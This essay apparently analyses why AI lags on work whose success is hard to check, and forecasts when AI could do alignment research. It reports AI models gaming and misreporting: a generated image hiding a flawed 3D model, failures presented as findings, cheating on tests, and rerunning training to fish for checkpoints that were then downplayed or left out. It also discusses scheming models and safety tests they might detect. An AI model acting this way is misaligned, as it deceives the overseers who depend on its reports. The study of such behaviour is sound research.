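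GDPval and the index both compare AI's work with a professional's, so human judgement alone can't explain why the scores are so far apart. Unlike most office tasks, the index's projects require specialist software for 3D models, video and sound. There are also far fewer public step-by-step records of people using such programs than of people writing reports.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that an AI judge's scores on the index were almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Opus 4.8. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, although its actual 3D model was flawed. To notice this, a judge has to open the file in the right program and inspect the 3D model. AI agents are worst at this kind of task, so an AI judge can overrate flawed work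 by an agent that shares its weakness.

The AI judge did put the models in the right order. Developers could use such a judge to tell which of two models is better, but they should be wary of using it as a training reward, because it would have rewarded the fake picture.

### Code that passes its tests

In programming, researchers can check a piece of work exactly and also ask people to judge it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the version of SWE-bench that people had screened for quality. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each patch, the maintainers decided whether they would accept it into the project.

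The reviewers were also strict with human patches, approving only 68% of 47 that the projects had already accepted. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches approved scored 50%. Approval rates were on average 35 percentage points below the test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it, with a standard error of 2.7 for the adjusted gap. About half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

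Some of the rejections were about style or the project's conventions, but others were for code that broke something else or failed to fix the problem, which the tests had missed. The tests rarely made the opposite mistake of rejecting a valid patch. When the maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 of the problems, they found a valid patch for only one problem.

The study doesn't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their patches after a review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. An earlier comparison by METR (2025) also suggested that automatic scores overestimate how useful AI agents are, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff did the reviewing.

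It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than approval rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had been the best available on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend either way. The kind of failure did change. Much of the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus was a shift from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. The next model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, improved mainly in code quality.

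### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI tested whether models could do the work of its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research project design and research on data centres. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help. Epoch AI graded the results by the standards it applies to employees.

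In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the rubric items. A person would still have had to correct every output, and the missing items may be the hardest ones, so this score doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer's was clean and simple.

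Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. If copies of a model judged each other, this kind of shared error would spoil training.

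The sample is small, with eleven tasks from one organisation, and the selection makes AI look slightly worse than it is. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If researchers keep removing the tasks that AI has mastered, a benchmark may never show that any task has fallen.

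### Fiction

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had writers from leading creative writing programmes and three AI models imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 159 readers, 28 of them with expert training in writing, chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

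When the models worked only from a prompt with instructions and examples, the expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and lower numbers favour the human writing. Other readers had no consistent preference. After the researchers gave a version of ChatGPT extra training on one author's complete works at a time, experts preferred the AI passages, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. The typical cost was $81 per author.

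The extra training was imitation, with no grader. This fits the earlier evidence that plentiful examples can make up for the lack of a check. But writing a short passage in somebody else's style is much easier than writing a novel, because there is no plot to sustain and the original author has already done the hard work of inventing the style.

Ordinary readers didn't share the experts' objections, so training a model with a grader built from ordinary readers' choices would have done little to improve the writing that experts disliked. Asking more ordinary readers would not have helped.

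Models have improved since then, though the evidence is less controlled. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing it could make for his readers. It produced a video with a twist ending from that single prompt, and he judged it to be about the level of a human expert. He knew that an AI had made it and had no human video for comparison. He also thinks important gaps remain but are now harder to describe, because they are no longer simple errors. If so, they will also be harder to put into a rubric.

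### One forecaster's predictions for 2026

Differences between forecasters can obscure differences between tasks, so it helps to look at one person's predictions across several fields. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence, chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing each harder one. This is how Planned Obsolescence scored them in mid-August:

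| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Hardest Olympiad problem: done | Paper for a top journal or conference: done in spirit |
| Playing games | *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old: done | *Slay the Spire 2* like a top player with 50 hours' practice: not done |
| Designing games | Two-hour visual novel as good as the weakest on sale: probably done | Excellent ten-hour text adventure: not done |
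| Video | Coherent four-minute story: close | Ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry: not done |
| Logistics | Child's birthday party for 20: unclear | Wedding for 100: far off |

Cotra considered AI progress well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, somewhat ahead in games and game design, and roughly on track in video and logistics. She had tried to make the tasks in each column about equally likely, so this is some evidence that AI progressed fastest, relative to expectations, where answers are easiest to check. The pattern could also come from errors in her forecasts, since she may have underestimated mathematics, as most forecasters did.

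The wedding shows that "judged by people" covers several different problems. Much of a wedding is easy to check, such as whether the venue is booked and the total is within budget. But an agent would have to deal with caterers, photographers and relatives for months, and one serious mistake could ruin the day. It also can't practise on thousands of real weddings. Cotra expects reliability and judgement to be the main obstacles. She thought an agent might already be able to organise the birthday party, but that setting up the agent might take more trouble and money than the party was worth.

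AI did not always match top human players in games with a clear score either. Mantell and Stewart report that by October, GPT-6 Astra was winning 35% of its runs at the hardest difficulty of *Slay the Spire 2*, while top human players win about 95%.

Cotra adds that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them disproportionately easy for AI. Even the wedding task can be described in one sentence, unlike a typical week in an office, so her list probably overstates how well AI would do at ordinary work.

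### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

The lack of a check for reports would matter much less if practice at mathematics also made models better at writing them. There is a reasonable case that such practice should help, since a model that has learned to plan, notice its own mistakes and try another approach can do the same when drafting a contract. But a check on a final answer does not reward tact, relevance or knowing what to leave out.

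*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) compared more than 20 published models and found that most of those with large gains in mathematics had gained little elsewhere. But when the researchers trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning improved results in other fields too, while imitating worked solutions often made them worse. This suggests that the training method mattered more than the subject. However, most of the tests in other fields had answers that a program could mark, so the experiment provides little evidence about work that people must judge.

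DeepSeek published results from successive stages of training its R1 model, which come closer to answering the question. One stage consisted mainly of practice at mathematics, programming and similar problems. A later stage added learned graders for helpfulness and other general qualities. Two of the tests measured how often a model judge preferred R1's answers to those of another model:

| Test | Before practice on checkable tasks | After it | Before the stage with learned graders | After it |
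|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| ArenaHard (difficult requests) | 77.0% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

Training on checkable tasks raised the mathematics score by 15 points but had mixed effects on the judged tests, where scores rose greatly once DeepSeek trained for them directly. However, R1 may partly have learned to write answers that model judges score highly, and human experts might see a smaller improvement.

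In 2024, people similarly preferred OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, to GPT-4o for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) suggests a possible remedy, which is to train models to reason at length before answering everyday requests and to reward the answers with a learned grader. Models trained this way beat models with ordinary preference training by 3 to 7 points on three tests of chat. Reasoning first can therefore help with tasks that people must judge, but it seems to help most when training includes those tasks.

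The evidence from 2026 compares finished models, and developers rarely disclose what those models were trained on. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. Skill therefore doesn't carry over completely even between two fields with automatic checks.

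On an adaptation of GDPval, Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a gap of that size means the newer model would be expected to win about 44% of comparisons between the two. But GPT-6 Astra took only 24 steps per task, against 45 for the older model, so its lower rating may reflect less work per task rather than less ability. It also scored higher than its predecessor on two other tests of office work, with 69% against 60% on business workflows and 31% against 27% on questions about professional documents.

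The experiments suggest that some skill carries over from checkable tasks to judged ones, but too little to replace training on the judged task. A better test would be to train copies of one model with the same amount of computing, some on checkable tasks only and some on judged tasks as well, and have human experts grade their work blind.

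## What the record implies for forecasting alignment research

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and of finding out whether they do. AI companies hope that AI will do more and more of this work, so that safety keeps up with capability. How much the record of other milestones helps forecast this shift depends on how people check the research, which varies widely across the field.

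### Three kinds of alignment research

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by the tools available for evaluating it. In "number-go-up" research, people try to improve a score. In normal science, such as biology, they test claims by experiment. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they have to weigh arguments, because experiments and formal methods such as proof don't help much.

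Weak-to-strong training is an example of number-go-up research. A weak model labels the training data for a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. Researchers score a training method by the share of the performance gap that it recovers:

(*s* − *w*)/(*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the weak model's accuracy, *c* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and *s* is its accuracy after training on the weak model's labels. If these are 60%, 90% and 81%, the method recovers 21 points of the 30-point gap, or 70%. A program can calculate this for any number of methods.

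A typical task in normal science is to test whether training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area makes it misbehave in others. Researchers can run the experiment and others can repeat it, but people have to decide whether the tests of misbehaviour are good. A conceptual task is to decide whether a model's good behaviour under close supervision is evidence of how it would behave if it could escape it.

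One alignment project can involve several kinds of questions. When a weak model supervises a strong one, researchers can easily calculate the share of the performance gap between them that the strong model recovers, but whether this setup resembles people supervising superhuman AI is a conceptual question.

### The argument that AI will lag

The argument that AI will master alignment research later than capabilities research, which aims to make AI more capable, is that AI is slow to master work whose success is hard to check. Much alignment research is hard to check, while a better training method soon raises benchmark scores.

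The record only weakly supports the claim that AI progresses slowly wherever success is hard to check. By February 2023, AI had completed about the same share of the human-judged tasks on the 2016 list as of the checkable ones, and language models could chat before they could add reliably. But in learning to chat, models had a vast number of examples to imitate, small errors did little harm, and people could recognise a good reply at once. Alignment research might lack all three advantages.

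The field's papers and online discussions give models many examples of what alignment research looks like. They give far fewer examples of how people do it, because a paper usually leaves out the abandoned ideas and the reasons for abandoning them. There are no examples of the hardest part, because nobody has yet aligned a system far more capable than people.

Tolerance for error depends on the task. A bad research idea does little harm if someone rejects it, but one mistake in the final judgement that a powerful system is safe could be disastrous. Much therefore depends on whether people can recognise good work.

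### Can experts recognise good alignment research?

For *TASTE*, an Anthropic study, Baig, Joren and Benton had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for experimental safety research. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each. One researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' scores only 53% of the time.

Researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They now held under a fifth of their judgements with strong confidence, and on those, agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 68%. The discussions showed that some disagreements came from misreading a proposal (17%). More came from differences that closer reading would not settle, either in expectations, such as whether a technique would generalise (23%), or in how researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility (21%).

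Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two judges each have a chance *p* of picking it, with independent errors. They agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 53% implies that *p*, the chance that a single judge is right, is about 0.62, and 68% implies 0.80. At 0.62, a majority vote would need about 25 judges to be right 90% of the time, and 25 would be too few if the judges share mistakes. However, one model wrote all the proposals, and judges might agree more often about proposals that differed more in quality.

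To test AI models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores matched those preferences 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the rest did no better than could be expected from guessing.

Even Fable 5's score may be partly luck. If 19 models each gave arbitrary but fixed answers to 92 independent pairs, the best would score about 60% on average. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of skill. Some of the models' errors look fixable. The models tended to pick whichever proposal better answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18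 pairs affected.

So alignment research lacks the quick, reliable judges that conversation had, at least for choosing between proposals. The study can't show who was right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced useful results.

### Mistakes that every judge shares

A judge who makes random errors is still useful, as the calculations for noisy judges showed. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) worry more about tasks "for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Their argument doesn't assume that AI is deliberately sabotaging the research. If people reward work that looks right to them, training will remove the mistakes they notice and leave the ones they miss.

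The main example is the overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). Researchers can't measure this directly, so they must combine many indirect tests, which may share an assumption.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or scheming. A safe model passes every test, and a scheming one passes each sound test half the time. If the model passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten tests depend on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that a scheming model passes all of them if the assumption is false. After ten passes, the chance of scheming is about 9%, and passing another 90 tests based on the same assumption would barely change it. Passing ten more tests based on a different assumption, with its own independent 10% chance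 of being false, would reduce it to about 1%.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI, because copies of a model have the same training and can produce far more work than people can review carefully. AI may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could then see that it is being tested.

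This is an argument about what could happen, and nobody has measured how often such errors survive review. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. For example, developers found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. Researchers can count such failures and check whether a new training method reduces them.

### Checks that are unsafe to run

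Science has often recovered from bad judgement by testing ideas and discarding those that fail. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin (2026) points out that some tests are too dangerous to run. A drug can be tested safely in a dish, but the results may reveal little about patients, and the more informative test of giving it to patients may kill them. In alignment, the most direct test of a method for controlling superhuman AI would be to build the AI, release it and see whether the method works.

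Capabilities research can get feedback more safely than alignment research can. It may be hard to tell whether an idea for a training method is good, but a company can eventually try it and look at benchmark scores or profits. Griffin claims only that getting this feedback is safe, not that making AI more capable is safe.

This is a better reason to expect alignment research to lag behind capabilities research than anything in the record of past milestones. It also shows why a clear success criterion isn't enough. "The system did not cause a catastrophe" is fairly clear, but no one can use it as a training score. The argument is strongest for systems much more capable than today's, because with weaker models researchers can often let a method fail and learn from the failure.

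### The case for automating it anyway

Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, argued in 2022 that developers could build AI about as good as people at alignment research and use it to help align its successors. Developers would then not need to work out how to align superhuman AI themselves. He thought people could supervise the AI's research because evaluating research is usually easier than doing it.

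That is probably true of most individual results. A reader can confirm a flaw in an experiment once someone points it out, even if the reader would never have found it. Confirming that no serious flaw remains is much harder, and an overall safety assessment depends on it. Leike's argument therefore applies better to most day-to-day research than to the final decision to trust a system.

Training on easier tasks might also carry over to harder ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it learns to design better ones. The experiments on mathematics and chat suggest that some skill would carry over, though probably too little to replace training on the real task. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, a model could learn to predict their results perfectly without learning much about honesty.

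Better evaluation could help with this. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue over a claim until a person has to judge only one small disputed step. Debate works less well when a conclusion rests on many uncertain and related pieces of evidence, as a safety assessment does. Bowkis and colleagues suggest trying such methods on questions that experts can answer but non-experts can't. If non-experts with AI help reach the experts' answers, the method has passed a test where the answers are known, but it hasn't been tested on questions that experts can't answer.

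Much alignment research can already be checked. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists weak-to-strong training among the tasks on which AI agents have beaten expert human performance. Carlsmith thinks that a good deal of alignment research resembles ordinary science, and that companies will want AI to be good at that for commercial reasons.

When AI speeds up the checkable parts of alignment research, the remaining work still limits the overall speedup. If people still have to do a fifth of the work at their usual speed, the whole can't go more than five times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. Nobody knows the real share, and it could grow, since people would have more AI-written research to judge.

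### What happened when AI tried to do research

In two tests from 2026, AI models worked on whole research problems. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether a model could invent a training method as good as a recent human one it had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and a strong existing method to improve on.

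GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. A more generous assessment put Sol at 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower. Newer models that had probably been exposed to the human paper did better without fully matching its method, so carrying out an idea was part of the difficulty, along with having one.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best results. If repeat runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will look about 1.5 points better than average even when the method doesn't help. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out.

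This research had a clear success criterion, improving a metric, but the models still failed. Models have done better on narrower tasks. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 set a new speed record for training a network to recognise small images, though it also exploited loopholes in the task.

Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper, from a team that included UK AI Security Institute staff, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. Claude had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as conference reviewers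 would.

The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, although most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the engineering to break down. The agents' judgement was much worse. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected its drafts, and it responded mostly by adding caveats.

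The AI reviewers noticed many of the same flaws as the human experts. If such reviewers are reliable, developers could use them to train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so the test can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

The evidence is thin. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, a bias that Kirgis and colleagues disclose. They repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but could not test Anthropic's strongest model.

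Neither test shows that AI is worse at alignment research than at capabilities research. Epoch AI's task was capabilities research, and in the other test the paper closer to alignment got the higher score. The agents lacked judgement about which experiments to run and when to give up on an idea, and both fields need that judgement. For now, the case for a lag specific to alignment rests on Griffin's argument about feedback.

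### Being able to do it and being able to tell

Forecasting when AI will be able to do alignment research is different from forecasting when anyone will be able to tell that it can. The second date could come long after the first, because the people measuring the ability may be less reliable than the AI.

If researchers pick the better of two proposals 62% of the time and a model always picks it, the model will agree with them only 62% of the time and look mediocre. A model that learned to predict the researchers' choices, including their mistakes, could agree with them 100% of the time and still be right only 62% of the time. On the clearer pairs in the Anthropic study, the same assumptions imply that a perfect judge would score about 87%, so noisy human judgements don't explain the models' low scores there.

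Small tests add to the delay. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model with 60% accuracy from one that guesses, researchers would need about 190 independent pairs, roughly twice as many as the study had.

Getting a paper accepted is not a reliable test either. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. If a mediocre AI-written paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance to announce.

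People can be slow to recognize a milestone even when the work is easier to check. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed this threshold in mid-July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low at the time.

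METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. This uncertainty remained after eleven weeks of unusual access, even though much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

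### What benchmark trends can forecast

Forecasters do well when they have a score and a recent history of it. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people, mostly early in their careers, made for the end of 2025. These are the results for five benchmarks related to AI research:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
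| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 is the level of human experts. OpenAI's o3 raised some of the starting scores while the survey was still open (to 24% on FrontierMath, for example), so the forecasts were less remarkable than they look in the table. They were still much better than the 2022 experts' dates for the tasks on the older list. Many respondents simply extended recent trends.

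One simple way to do this is with odds. If a score rises from 20% to 50% in a year, the odds of solving a problem quadruple, from 1 to 4 to 1 to 1. Another year at the same rate would bring them to 4 to 1, or 80%.

The same people did worse on effects outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", and it did. These misses show that a good benchmark forecast isn't enough to predict what AI will do in the world. Epoch AI makes a similar point about RE-Bench, whose problems are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike most real AI research.

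Trends can therefore help most in forecasting alignment work that aims to improve a measurable score. Research judgement has hardly any trend to extend, because nearly all the models in Anthropic's study scored close to chance. Progress on it could be sudden or slow.

### A forecast for each kind of work

The following forecasts are for the end of 2028. For number-go-up research, the milestone is that AI matches or beats recent human methods, which it has not seen, on at least five of ten alignment problems, each with its own score. For normal science, it is that expert reviewers who don't know whether AI or a professional researcher wrote a paper accept AI's papers on unpublished alignment questions as often as the researchers' papers. For conceptual research, it is that AI judges whether arguments about the safety of future systems are sound at least as reliably as leading researchers do.

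The chance that people will know AI has reached a milestone equals the chance that AI has reached it times the chance that, if it has, a convincing public test will exist.

| Kind of research | AI can do it | Convincing test, if it can | Recognised ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Normal science | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Conceptual | 45% | 15% | 7% |

The first two columns of percentages are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably change most of them by 15 points or more. Number-go-up research gets 90% because scores on checkable tasks such as FrontierMath's have risen so fast. The estimate is no higher because Epoch AI's test shows that inventing a good method can still be hard when the score is clear.

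In normal science, agents can already do the engineering, and companies have a strong commercial reason to improve the judgement they lacked. Models improved quickly on GDPval's office tasks but still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees. A research project also leaves more room for bad decisions than an office task with a full brief.

The estimate for conceptual research is the least certain. Models may become good at it by imitating careful arguments and applying skills from other fields, just as they learned conversation without a clear test of success. If that happens, experts will struggle to confirm it, because they agree with one another only slightly more often than chance. Alignment research is also most likely to lag behind capabilities research in conceptual work. In number-go-up research and normal science, alignment and capabilities need much the same skills, so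 any lag should be short.

New tests should change these numbers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and newer models. Suppose reviewers accept three of ten AI papers without knowing who wrote them. If this result is three times as likely if AI will reach the normal science milestone by the end of 2028 as if it won't, the odds rise from 70:30 to 210:30, and the estimate rises from 70% to about 88%. A result that was three times as likely if AI won't reach the milestone by then would lower the estimate from 70% to about 44%.

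For number-go-up research, the most useful evidence would be a repeat of Epoch AI's test with several unseen human methods. If the best models of late 2027 still achieve less than half the human gain on most of them, the 90% forecast is too high. More misleading write-ups would lower the chance that people recognize the models' ability more than the chance that the models have it, because people would have to check every result themselves.

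A higher score on the Anthropic benchmark would not raise the conceptual forecast much, since a model could score higher by learning the researchers' tastes. A more informative test would be to fund a random sample of the proposals, record which ones produced useful results, and check whether models had predicted this better than researchers had. Even that would only test judgement about experiments, so conceptual work would need other evidence. For example, models might find errors in safety arguments that experts had accepted, and the experts might agree that the errors were serious.
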